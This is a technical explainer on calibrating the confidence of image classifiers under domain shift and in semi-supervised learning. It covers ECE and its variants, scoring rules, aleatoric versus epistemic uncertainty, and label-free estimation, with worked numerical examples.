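# Calibrated uncertainty under domain shift in semi-supervised vision models

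## Confidence, calibration and the kinds of domain shift

An image classifier assigns a probability to each class in a fixed list. It is well calibrated if those probabilities match how often it is right, so that answers given a probability of 80% are correct about 80% of the time. Calibration is harder to achieve and to check in two common settings. One is domain shift, where the images seen in use differ from the training images. The other is semi-supervised learning, where most of the training images are unlabeled.

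The accuracy of these probabilities matters because people act on them. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) gives two examples. If a self-driving car's obstacle detector has low confidence, the car should rely more on its other sensors for braking. If a diagnosis network has low confidence, a doctor should take over. Both safeguards fail when the network is wrong but has high confidence.

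### From logits to confidence

Take a network that sorts objects in street scenes into three classes: pedestrian, cyclist and car. For one image its last layer produces three raw scores, the logits, with values 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\exp(z_1)+\exp(z_2)+\exp(z_3)}$$

The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which sum to about 11.21, so the probabilities are 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The network predicts "pedestrian", and its confidence, the probability of the predicted class, is 0.66.

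Doubling all three logits leaves the winning class the same but raises the confidence to 0.86. Accuracy depends only on which logit is largest, while confidence also depends on the gaps between the logits, which training can widen. Guo and colleagues described how a network that already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can still lower its training loss by raising its confidence. Training therefore keeps pushing the probabilities up after the predicted classes have stopped changing.

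The softmax also has no output for "none of these". Its values sum to one for any image, so a classifier with the classes pedestrian, cyclist and car divides all the probability among those three even when the image shows a horse. With three classes, the confidence can't fall below one third.

### What calibration means

Write $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted class, $Y$ for the true class and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence. In the definition that Guo and colleagues use, a model is perfectly calibrated if

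$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p, a fraction p of the predictions made with that confidence are correct. It is overconfident when its confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident when its confidence is lower. No real model meets the calibration condition exactly, and no finite test set could prove that one did, so researchers estimate the gap between confidence and accuracy. They most often use the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages this gap over groups of predictions with similar confidence.

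The probability in that formula is taken over a particular population of images and labels, so a model is calibrated only relative to a population. A network that is well calibrated on one hospital's scans may be poorly calibrated on another's. Guo and colleagues assumed that training, validation and test images came from the same distribution. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, dropped that assumption for supervised models, which learn only from labelled images, and found that calibrating on validation data did not guarantee calibration on shifted data.

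Networks' overconfidence has changed as their designs have changed. In 2017 Guo and colleagues compared a 5-layer network of an old design with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes. The old network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy, while the deeper network was more accurate but substantially overconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reported that the calibration of some newer model families decays so slowly under shift that their loss of accuracy probably matters more in practice. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues found that classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models (large networks with broad prior training) were consistently better calibrated than classifiers trained from scratch. These results all come from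 supervised models, so they don't show what happens when a network also trains on its own predictions.

### Calibration, accuracy and the ranking of errors

Suppose three classifiers label the same 1,000 images and each gets 700 right. The last column of the table gives the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

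| Classifier | Confidence | Right at that confidence | Calibrated? | Right ranks above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 on every image | 70% | Yes | 0.50 |
| B | 0.99 on 700 images, 0.95 on 300 | 100% and 0% | No | 1.00 |
| C | 0.90 on 500 images, 0.50 on 500 | 90% and 50% | Yes | 0.74 |

A classifier that always reports its average accuracy as its confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding errors. A doctor who wanted to review the doubtful cases could not tell which ones they were. For example, if 70% of the images show cars, a model can answer "car" with confidence 0.70 every time. Ovadia and colleagues described a model that returns the overall class frequencies for every input as perfectly calibrated but uninformative.

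Classifier B has the opposite fault. A cut-off at 0.97 catches all 300 errors, but its confidence of 0.95 is badly misleading because every prediction that carries it is wrong. Using an uncertainty score to separate wrong predictions from right ones is called misclassification detection, and it depends only on the order of the scores. A decision that weighs the consequences of errors, such as whether a 5% risk of a missed tumour is acceptable, requires accurate probabilities.

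A classifier that is overconfident on night images and underconfident on day images may look calibrated on average across both. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) make this point about medical tests in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. A patient wants to know how reliable the test is in her case, and its average reliability is a poor substitute.

### Two sources of uncertainty

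A network's uncertainty can be aleatoric, meaning it comes from randomness or ambiguity in the data, or epistemic, meaning it comes from a lack of knowledge that further information could in principle remove. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's example of aleatoric uncertainty is a fair coin toss, which nobody can predict with better than 50% accuracy. Their example of epistemic uncertainty is someone who speaks no Swahili guessing whether "kichwa" means head or tail. The chance of being right is again 50%, but a dictionary would settle the question.

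If a distant figure on the road covers six blurred pixels, uncertainty about whether it is a pedestrian or a cyclist is aleatoric, because a million more training images would not settle it. A sharp picture of a recumbent bicycle raises epistemic uncertainty if the training set contained none, and a few labelled examples might remove it. *JUCAL* (2026), a method paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, describes a limiting case in which someone knows the exact probability of each class for an image. That person would have no epistemic uncertainty about the image, even if several classes remained possible.

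A single softmax value cannot keep the two apart. To see why, train ten networks on the same data from different random starts and average their outputs, an arrangement called an ensemble. For one image, all ten networks give pedestrian 0.5 and cyclist 0.5. For another, five networks give pedestrian 1.0 and five give cyclist 1.0. The averages are identical and so is the confidence, 0.5. A standard formula splits the difference:

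$$\text{total entropy} = \text{average entropy of the members} + \text{disagreement between the members}$$

Suppose an ensemble of ten networks sorts images into two classes. For one image, every network gives each class a probability of 0.5. For another, five networks give one class a probability of 1.0, and the other five do the same for the other class. The average prediction is 0.5 for each class in both cases, so its entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread, is log 2, or about 0.69. For the first image, all of that entropy comes from uncertainty within the individual networks, the usual estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. For the second, all of it comes from disagreement between the networks, the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty. An ordinary classifier is a single network, so it can't reveal this disagreement, and any one of the ten would have a confidence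 of 1.0 on the second image.

In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) trained supervised networks on handwritten digits, including deliberately ambiguous ones, and tested them on pictures of clothing. The entropy of the softmax output was high for the ambiguous digits, as it should be. For the clothing, it took arbitrary values, low for one network and high for another trained on the same data.

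Softmax scores are still useful on ordinary benchmarks, which contain few ambiguous images. In tests by Mukhoti and colleagues, softmax entropy distinguished CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of house numbers with a ranking score of 94.4%. Their own method, which measures how densely the training images surround a new one in the network's internal features, scored 97.9%. Softmax scores are less reliable when familiar images are themselves ambiguous, which Mukhoti and colleagues say happens in driving and medical diagnosis.

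More elaborate methods do not guarantee a clean separation of the two components of uncertainty either. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) applied the entropy formula to twelve supervised methods on ImageNet, a large photograph benchmark. The two components rose and fell together for every method, with a rank correlation of at least 0.78. Some correlation was unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training set, but the paper's estimate of that share was at most 0.45.

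The definitions of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are also disputed. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers use the two terms for more than two quantities, and that the popular disagreement term can be a poor estimate of how much uncertainty further data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes the word "reducible". It proves that there is a case in which no amount of data from the deployment distribution lowers the uncertainty, yet a single observation obtained another way removes all of it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman had already shown that the division depends on the setting, since two overlapping classes may become separable when a second feature is measured. The terms therefore make sense only once the classes, the inputs and the kind of further data available are fixed,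 and for semi-supervised learning the kind of further data matters most.

### Three kinds of shift

The labelled training images come from the source domain, and people use the model in a shifted domain, called the target domain. Let $p(x, y)$ be the distribution of images $x$ and labels $y$ in the source domain. The target distribution can differ from $p(x, y)$ in several ways.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of images, $p(x)$, changes, but the relation between image and label, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. For example, a second hospital may stain tissue with a different protocol, which changes the colours of the slides but not whether the tissue contains a tumour. Rain and dusk similarly change how a road looks to a car's camera, but not which objects are on it. Ovadia and colleagues use the term broadly, for any altered image whose true label is still one of the known classes.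 If the source data contain no such images, $p(y \mid x)$ is undefined for them in the source, and a network's confidence on them is extrapolation.

Label shift, or prevalence shift in medicine, changes how common each class is, $p(y)$, but not how each class looks, $p(x \mid y)$. This change alone can ruin calibration. Suppose a classifier was trained on scans of which half showed disease, and that for some group of scans its confidence of 0.80 in disease is exactly right. The odds of disease in that group are 4 to 1. If the classifier is then used in a screening programme where 10% of people have the disease, the odds for such scans fall, by Bayes' rule, to 4 × (0.1/0.9), or 0.44 to 1. The correct probability is now 0.31, but the classifier still gives 0.80.

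The third possibility is an image of a class that is not on the list. *Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data* (Williams, De Martini and colleagues, 2024) shows a horse on the road in front of a car whose network, which assigns a class to every pixel, has no class for horses. Every class the network can assign to the horse is wrong, so accuracy on those pixels is zero. Softmax confidence over K classes cannot drop below 1/K, so a classifier with a fixed list of classes is always overconfident on such pixels. Williams and colleagues classify this uncertainty as aleatoric, because no setting of the network's weights could produce the right class. They classify uncertainty about a known class with an unfamiliar appearance as epistemic, because more varied labelled images would help. Someone who could add "horse" to the list would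 classify the first case differently.

An out-of-distribution input can be a known class that looks different or an unknown class, and a result about one need not hold for the other. Real shifts also combine several changes. In the chest X-ray and retina data of Roschewitz and colleagues, scanner, prevalence and patient population all change together, so a rise in calibration error there has no single cause.

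### Semi-supervised learning and where the unlabelled images come from

Labelling images costs more than collecting them, so semi-supervised learning trains on a small labelled set and a much larger unlabelled one. It adds a loss on the unlabelled images to the usual loss on the labelled ones. *On the Importance of Calibration in Semi-Supervised Learning* (Loh, Dangovski and colleagues, 2022) describes the two common ingredients. Consistency regularisation makes predictions agree across altered versions of an image. Pseudo-labelling treats the network's predicted class for an unlabelled image as the true label and trains on it, often only when the confidence exceeds a threshold close to 1.

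With such a threshold, confidence helps determine what the network learns next. The earlier image with logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 has a confidence of 0.66, so a threshold of 0.95 keeps it out of training. Multiplying the logits by five raises the confidence to 0.99, and the image enters training as a pedestrian, with no new evidence that it shows one. If it shows a cyclist, training reinforces the network's mistake. Loh and colleagues call this confirmation bias and see overconfidence as its cause.

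What a model can learn about a domain shift from unlabelled images depends on where the images come from. For example, *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) includes a task of finding tumours in tissue slides from five hospitals. The unlabelled images number about 1.8 million from the three source hospitals, 600,000 from a hospital reserved for tuning and 600,000 from the target hospital.

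**(a) Unlabelled images from the source domain, with shift only at deployment.** Someone trains the network on the 1.8 million source images and then installs it at the target hospital. The network can learn more exactly how source images vary and where the classes separate, but it learns nothing about the target's stains. Loh and colleagues' main experiments, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, use unlabelled and test images from the source domain, so they measure calibration without the shift.

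**(b) Unlabelled images from the target domain.** The network trains on images with the new stains, but without diagnoses. Many researchers call this unsupervised domain adaptation. The images provide information about the target's $p(x)$ but not its labels. Suppose the network flagged half the slides at the original hospital and flags 15% at the new one. Tumours may be rarer there, or the new stain may keep the network from detecting them. The unlabelled slides alone cannot distinguish these explanations, but a modest batch of labelled ones could. This resembles the construction in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, where the missing knowledge also has to come from another source.

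Access to target images does not ensure a benefit either. In 2021, Sagawa and colleagues tested methods that use unlabelled data across eight datasets. Many did no better than standard supervised training, and the only clear successes were on the tissue slides and a set of satellite images. These results concern task performance, not calibration. Some of the datasets also include unlabelled images from extra domains that are neither source nor target, such as 3,215 additional wildlife cameras. A network can learn from such images how much appearance varies from place to place, but they do not show the target itself.

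**(c) Unlabelled images that include unknown classes.** Williams and colleagues trained on unsorted, unlabelled driving footage in which familiar objects, unfamiliar-looking ones and objects of no known class appear in the same frame. A network can learn from such images that some things fit none of its classes, provided the training method lets it abstain. Their method allows this by enforcing consistency only on the pixels it treats as certain. A method that must assign every confident pixel a class from the closed list will give an unknown object, such as a horse, the pseudo-label of a known class. Arrangement (c) can overlap with (a) or (b), since unknown objects appear in both source and target footage. Williams and colleagues' footage belongs to both (b) and (c).

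## How calibration is measured

Researchers measure calibration on labelled test images. Few predictions have exactly the same confidence, so researchers group them into confidence ranges, or bins, such as 0.90 to 1.00, and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The studies that examine these measures most closely used supervised models. The same calculation works for semi-supervised models, but the reported numbers may not hold for them.

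### Reliability diagrams and ECE

A reliability diagram has confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical one, with a point or bar for each bin. The points of a calibrated model lie on the diagonal, and points below the diagonal mean overconfidence. The expected calibration error reduces the diagram to one number. For $n$ predictions in bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m)-\text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

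where $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in the bin. A bin with many predictions therefore counts for more than one with few.

Suppose a model classifies 100 clean images. It has confidence 0.95 on 80 of them and gets 76 right, which is 95%. It has confidence 0.65 on the other 20 and gets 13 right, which is 65%. The gaps are zero, so the ECE is 0. Then the same model classifies 100 images taken in fog:

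| Confidence | Images | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share of images × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 70 | 49 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.175 |
| 0.65 | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.045 |

The ECE is now 0.22. Accuracy fell from 89% to 64%, while average confidence fell only from 0.89 to 0.86.

### Where ECE goes wrong

Calibration errors inside a bin can cancel. For example, suppose a bin from 0.80 to 0.90 holds 100 predictions, 50 with confidence 0.82 and 50 with confidence 0.88, of which 47 and 38 are right, respectively. Average confidence is 0.85 and accuracy is 85%, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE. Splitting the bin at 0.85 gives a gap of 0.12 on each side, and so an ECE of 0.12 over these 100 predictions.

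Narrower bins reduce this problem but hold fewer images, so the accuracy in each is noisier. Because ECE adds up absolute gaps, noise in either direction raises it. A perfectly calibrated model with the confidences of the clean example would have an average ECE of about 0.03 on random samples of 100 images. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* therefore distinguishes a bias from binning, which always lowers the estimate, from a bias due to small samples, which always raises it. For the squared gap in a bin of $n_i$ images, the small-sample bias is

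$$\frac{1}{n_i}\bigl(\text{Var}[A]+\text{Var}[C]-2\,\text{Cov}[A,C]\bigr)$$

where $A$ is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and $C$ is the confidence. The variance of $A$ is greatest when accuracy is 50%, so the bias is usually larger for weaker models. Domain shift lowers accuracy, and part of a measured rise in ECE on a small shifted test set can come from this bias alone.

The choice of bins can reverse a conclusion. The same paper, from 2021, compared ResNet classifiers that differed in size and pretraining. After temperature scaling, which rescales the logits by a single number, ECE increased with classification error for some bin counts and decreased for others. The paper recommends looking at accuracy and ECE together, because the set of models that no other model beat on both measures rarely changed with the binning.

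ECE also uses only the probability of the predicted class. Suppose one model assigns an image a probability of 0.60 for pedestrian and 0.40 for cyclist, and another assigns it 0.60 for pedestrian and 0.40 for car. ECE treats the two predictions as identical, although a self-driving vehicle's planning software might respond to them differently.

### Adaptive and classwise variants

Neural networks' confidences tend to cluster near 1, which leaves many bins of equal width almost empty. Adaptive or equal-mass binning instead sets the edges so that every bin holds the same number of predictions. Classwise ECE deals with the neglected classes. It takes the probability for each class $k$ in turn, bins all images by that probability, compares it with how often class $k$ is the true class, and averages over the $K$ classes:

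$$\text{classwise ECE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_{m,k}|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{frequency}_k(B_{m,k})-\text{probability}_k(B_{m,k})\bigr|$$

Canonical calibration is even stricter because it requires the whole vector of predicted probabilities to match the class frequencies among images that receive that vector. With many classes, few images have similar vectors, so canonical calibration is hard to estimate.

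Calibration errors from different papers are often not comparable, even when they have the same name. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2023) averages a squared version of the classwise error over classes, while its follow-up, *LaSCal* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2024), sums it. For a 20-layer ResNet trained on an unbalanced version of CIFAR-100, the earlier paper reports an error of 0.66 and the later one 65.66, a hundredfold difference that comes from summing over the 100 classes instead of averaging.

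The variants can also rank methods differently. In a test on product reviews, Popordanoska and colleagues compared their calibration method with an older one. The older method had a lower classwise error (2.13 against 2.72) but a higher ECE (3.48 against 2.78), with all values multiplied by 100.

*A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) examined how often such disagreements occur by comparing how different measures ranked 117,702 supervised convolutional networks. ECE's ranking agreed with most of the others despite its known flaws. The exception was classwise error with equal-mass bins, whose ranking ran counter to the others on a reduced version of ImageNet with 120 classes. Tao and colleagues suspect that equal-mass binning puts a broad range of probabilities into one bin, and they conclude that the measure may be unreliable. Disagreement alone doesn't show that,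 since classwise error covers probabilities that ECE ignores. Popordanoska and colleagues' papers on label shift use this kind of measure, so their results don't necessarily apply to ECE.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule gives each prediction a penalty based on its probabilities and the true class. It is proper if a forecaster can't lower the expected penalty by reporting anything other than the true probabilities, and strictly proper if every other report raises it. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the predicted probabilities $p_{ik}$ and the true label, where $y_{ik}$ is 1 for the true class of image $i$ and 0 for the rest:

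$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_{ik}-y_{ik})^2$$

The simplest case is a forecast of whether a prediction is right. If the true chance of being right is $q$ and the model reports $p$, the expected squared error is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The term $(p-q)^2$ is zero only when $p=q$. The remaining term depends on how uncertain the outcome is, not on $p$, so it is best to report $p=q$.

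ECE does not have this property. Of the three classifiers compared earlier, A reported a confidence of 0.70 for every image, while C reported 0.90 for half the images and 0.50 for the rest. Both have an ECE of 0, but this two-outcome Brier score is 0.21 for A and 0.17 for C, because C's confidence better separates correct predictions from incorrect ones.

The Brier score has its own drawback under shift because it mixes calibration with accuracy. In the 100-image example, it rises from 0.08 on the clean images to 0.27 in fog. Only 0.05 of that rise comes from the gaps between confidence and accuracy. The rest comes from the fog images being harder for the model, and would remain even with perfect calibration within the two groups. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* dealt with this by fitting a line that predicts each model's Brier score from its classification error, then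 comparing the residuals.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the true class. Like the Brier score, it is strictly proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more severely. The penalty is 3.0 when the true class gets a probability of 0.05 and 6.9 at 0.001, with no upper limit, so a handful of mislabelled test images can dominate the average. Roschewitz and colleagues point out that the Brier score needs no bins and covers the whole set of probabilities, and it is sensible to report it alongside ECE.

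### Detecting errors and abstaining

The usual measure of misclassification detection is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 0.5 means the confidence scores are no better than chance. In the 100-image example, the AUROC falls from 0.75 on the clean images to 0.59 in fog.

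The AUPR (area under the precision-recall curve) treats errors as the positive class. Precision is the share of flagged predictions that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong predictions that get flagged. A random score has an expected precision equal to the error rate, so the AUPR tends to rise when a model makes more mistakes. In the example, it rises from 0.26 to 0.42 in fog, even though the confidence has become worse at separating errors from correct answers, as measured by the AUROC. Comparing AUPR across domains is misleading unless the error rates appear beside it.

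The best-calibrated model may not be the best at detecting errors. The table compares the original model on the fog images with two alternatives. One is a corrected version that replaces confidences of 0.95 with 0.70 and 0.65 with 0.50. The other makes the same predictions as the original but always reports a confidence of 0.64. The last column gives the number of errors a person would find by reviewing the 30 least confident images, or 30 random images if all confidences are tied.

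| Confidence on the fog images | ECE | Brier (right or wrong) | AUROC | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.95 and 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 15 of 36 |
| Corrected: 0.70 and 0.50 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 15 of 36 |
| Constant: 0.64 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.50 | about 11 of 36 |

The constant model has a lower ECE than the original but is worse for choosing which images to review. The correction fully fixes the ECE but makes no difference to the reviewer's choice of images.

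Some papers also use AUROC to measure how well a model tells out-of-distribution images from familiar ones. That is a separate task, since a model may classify an unfamiliar-looking image correctly. Tao and colleagues found that this kind of score did not track ECE across networks of widely varying accuracy, and advise caution in using it as evidence of calibration.

A risk-coverage curve shows how a model's error rate changes as it abstains more often. Coverage is the share of images the model answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. On clean images, the model has a risk of 11% at full coverage and 5% at 80% coverage, where it answers only when its confidence is at least 0.95. If the model's owner accepts a 5% risk and adopts that threshold, the model will answer 70% of images in fog and get 30% of those wrong. Abstention still helps slightly, since the risk at full coverage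 would be 36%, but because of miscalibration, the threshold chosen on clean images no longer keeps the risk near 5%.

Accuracy can matter more than calibration in such a system. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* compared two supervised ImageNet models under a scheme with a fixed penalty for abstaining and a higher one for errors. The model with an error rate 8 percentage points lower incurred a smaller penalty at every abstention rate up to 70%, even though the other model's ECE was 0.009 lower. That ECE difference is much smaller than the 0.22 in the fog example, so the result provides little evidence about models that become badly miscalibrated under shift.

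### Results by domain and severity

A single calibration score for a mixed test set can hide the effect of domain shift. Pooling the clean and fog images gives an ECE of 0.11, which is wrong for both. Benchmarks therefore often apply shift at several levels of severity. ImageNet-C, for instance, applies blur, pixelation and other corruptions to ImageNet photographs at five levels, and plotting calibration error against severity shows where calibration starts to fail.

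Artificial corruptions are convenient but may not predict how a model handles a new scanner or location, so Roschewitz and colleagues used natural shifts across eight classification tasks, from wildlife photographs to mammograms. They found that better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on unshifted images, a trade-off that a paper leaves out if it reports only the shifted result.

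Whether good calibration on one dataset predicts good calibration on another depends on what changes between them. Tao and colleagues trained each network design separately on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and found little correlation between the designs' ECE on the two, even though both datasets consist of similar small photographs. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* compared results on ImageNet and on altered or harder images of the same classes, and found that the best-calibrated models largely remained the best. A design may therefore need testing again on each new task, though the ranking of trained models may hold when only the images' appearance changes. The second finding comes from comparing broad model families and does not guarantee that any one model's ECE stays low.

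### Pixels and patients

Segmentation models assign a class to every pixel, or to every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) in a medical scan, and most of these are easy to classify. Suppose a model labels 980,000 voxels of a brain scan with confidence 0.99 and gets 99% of them right. It labels the other 20,000, around a tumour's edge, with confidence 0.90 and gets 60% right. Its confidence at the edge is far too high, but the ECE is only 0.006 because the edge makes up 2% of the voxels.

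*Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues, 2026) therefore used two further measures. Average calibration error weights all non-empty bins equally, which gives 0.15 for the invented scan. Boundary-aware ECE measures calibration at different distances from an object's true edge.

ECE also depends on whether researchers pool voxels from all patients or compute it for each scan and then average. If confidence is 0.90 everywhere, but accuracy is 80% on one patient's scan and 100% on another's of equal size, pooling gives an ECE of 0 and averaging gives 0.10. The per-scan average is closer to what a doctor needs, but per-scan estimates can be unstable when some bins hold only a few voxels. Kirscher and colleagues therefore computed ECE per image and pooled voxels only for the average calibration error.

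Neighbouring voxels in a scan tend to be wrong together, so confidence intervals should treat the patient, rather than the voxel, as the independent unit. Kirscher and colleagues used a bootstrap, which redraws the test set many times to see how much a result varies. They resampled their three random data splits first and then whole cases within each split. In their supervised models, changing the number of bins from 20 to 50 hardly altered the ECE or the ranking of methods, in contrast to the reversal found for whole-image classifiers in 2021. A likely reason is that scans contain so many voxels that fewer bins are thinly filled.

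### Estimating calibration without target labels

After deployment there are usually plenty of target images but no labels for them. Running the model on these images gives its confidence and the number of predictions in each bin. The only missing quantity is the accuracy in each bin, which importance weighting estimates from labelled source images.

Let $p_s$ and $p_t$ be the source and target distributions, and let $a(x,y)$ be 1 if the model's prediction for image $x$ matches the label $y$ and 0 otherwise. The target accuracy is

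$$\mathbb{E}_t[a] = \int a(x,y)\,p_t(y\mid x)\,p_t(x)\,dx\,dy = \int a(x,y)\,p_s(y\mid x)\,\frac{p_t(x)}{p_s(x)}\,p_s(x)\,dx\,dy = \mathbb{E}_s[w(x)\,a]$$

with the weight $w(x)=p_t(x)/p_s(x)$. Applied to a single bin, this gives the estimate

$$\widehat{\text{accuracy}}_t(B)=\frac{\sum_{i\in B} w(x_i)\,a_i}{\sum_{i\in B} w(x_i)}.$$

The second equality replaces $p_t(y\mid x)$ with $p_s(y\mid x)$, which is valid only under covariate shift. If the new hospital defines the disease differently, the estimate is wrong no matter how many images it uses. The formula also requires source images wherever there are target images, because otherwise $p_s(x)$ is zero.

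Suppose a model assigns confidence 0.95 to 100 labelled source images. It classifies 89 of the 90 daytime images and 6 of the 10 night images correctly, so its overall accuracy is also 95%. In the target domain, half the images with that confidence are night images. Each source night image therefore gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each daytime image gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. With these weights, the estimated target accuracy is 79%, so the model is overconfident by 0.16 in this bin.

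The estimate rests heavily on ten images, and changing the outcome for one of them would move it by 5 percentage points. With these weights, the 100 images are worth about as much as 36 equally weighted ones. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) identifies the same difficulty in regression, where a few large ratios can greatly inflate the variance. It raises the estimated ratios to different powers, from no correction to full correction, and averages the resulting models. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a relative ratio instead, here written for images alone:

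$$w_\alpha(x)=\frac{p_t(x)}{\alpha\,p_t(x)+(1-\alpha)\,p_s(x)}$$

This weight cannot exceed $1/\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.1$, the night weight in the example drops from 5 to 3.6 and the estimated accuracy becomes 83%. The estimate is steadier but closer to the source accuracy.

These remedies can't supply missing data. If the source set has no night images, the weighted average describes only daytime ones. Even with some overlap, *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) states that estimating an average under covariate shift has no efficient solution in general, so any method must assume something about the distributions or the quantity it averages. For images, the ratio usually comes from a second classifier that separates source from target images. If two hospitals' stains look different enough, that classifier will separate them almost perfectly, and the ratios will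 be close to zero or very large.

*Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) gives a more precise condition for calibration to carry over under covariate shift. Among images that receive the same scores from the model, the average true class probabilities must be the same in both domains. The day and night example violates this condition because the model is wrong more often on night images with confidence 0.95, and these make up a larger part of the target. The condition can be checked without target labels by training an additional classification head on source labels to estimate the true probabilities, but these estimates could be wrong on unfamiliar images.

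Label shift needs a different estimator. In 2023, Popordanoska and colleagues presented one that combines the labelled source images with the target model outputs. Its weights are ratios of class frequencies, $\omega_c = p_t(Y=c)/p_s(Y=c)$. Since each class looks the same in both domains, Bayes' rule gives

$$P_t(Y=c\mid \text{bin})=\frac{\omega_c\,P_s(Y=c,\ \text{bin})}{P_t(\text{bin})}.$$

The disease classifier discussed earlier was trained where half the patients were ill and used where 10% are. Of 1,000 source scans, 100 receive a probability of 0.80 for disease, and 80 of those show disease. The weight is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for scans with disease and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for scans without it. Applying these weights to the 80 scans with disease and the 20 without gives 16 and 36, so about 52 of 1,000 target scans should fall in the same bin. The estimated frequency of disease in the bin is 16/52,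 which matches the 31% calculated earlier, so the classifier is overconfident by 0.49 in this bin.

The 10% prevalence has to be estimated from unlabelled target data. Suppose the classifier flags 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones in the source data, and 18% of all patients in the target data. If the target prevalence is $q$, then $0.9q+0.1(1-q)=0.18$, so $q=0.10$. This works only because label shift assumes that the classifier flags ill and healthy patients at the same rates in both datasets. A new scanner could break that assumption by changing how often the classifier flags ill patients.

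Popordanoska and colleagues compared their estimates with calibration errors computed from the true target labels. On an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10, a 20-layer network had an error of 0.88, and the estimate was 0.89. On wildlife photographs, a large vision transformer had an error of 0.75 on the source and 1.08 on the target, and the estimate was 1.38. This estimate was nearly as far from the target error as the source error was, but it was too high, which is the more cautious direction. All of these models were supervised.

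*LaSCal* also uses the estimate to choose a temperature for correcting the model. On tissue slides, the estimate was too high with 1,000 samples and needed about 4,000 to be accurate. The method assumes the target has no new classes, and the paper leaves a consistent estimator for covariate shift to future work.

Later related work has focused on estimating accuracy. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki et al., 2025) introduced a method for two-class models on tabular data, so its success is weak evidence that it would work on images. Kivimäki (2025) notes in a presentation of the method that it has no guarantee when the relation between input and label changes or when target inputs fall outside the range of the source.

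For networks that adapt to the target using its unlabelled images, Hu, Liang and colleagues calibrate without importance weights, on an artificial labelled set made by blending target images. *Calibration of Network Confidence for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Using Estimated Accuracy* estimates accuracy on the target by adjusting accuracy on the source. Both methods are closer to semi-supervised learning than the label-shift tests are, because the network has already trained on the images it is being calibrated for.

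### Validation with few labels

Semi-supervised projects start with few labels, and labels held out for validation can't be used for training. Suppose a team has 40 labelled images, four for each of ten classes, and holds out 20. If the model is perfectly calibrated with a confidence of 0.90 on every image, its ECE measured on sets of 20 still averages about 0.05, even with a single bin. Estimating the model's 90% accuracy to within 5 percentage points, at roughly 95% confidence, would take about 140 images. A reliability diagram with ten filled bins would need far more.

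Teams may choose thresholds and training settings on a large labelled validation set, but the results then don't show how the method performs for a user with only 40 labels. Others use the test set itself, as some medical segmentation work does to select checkpoints, which inflates the results. Pseudo-labels can't replace a labelled validation set, because if each one is the model's own predicted class, the model appears 100% accurate and even gross overconfidence looks like underconfidence.

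The label-free estimators don't solve this problem either, because they also rely on labelled source images. Popordanoska and colleagues found that fewer than 20 source samples per class made the class weights unreliable, and the project above has four per class. Its labelled set may also be balanced across classes by design while its unlabelled images are not, in which case validating on the labelled set adds a label shift.

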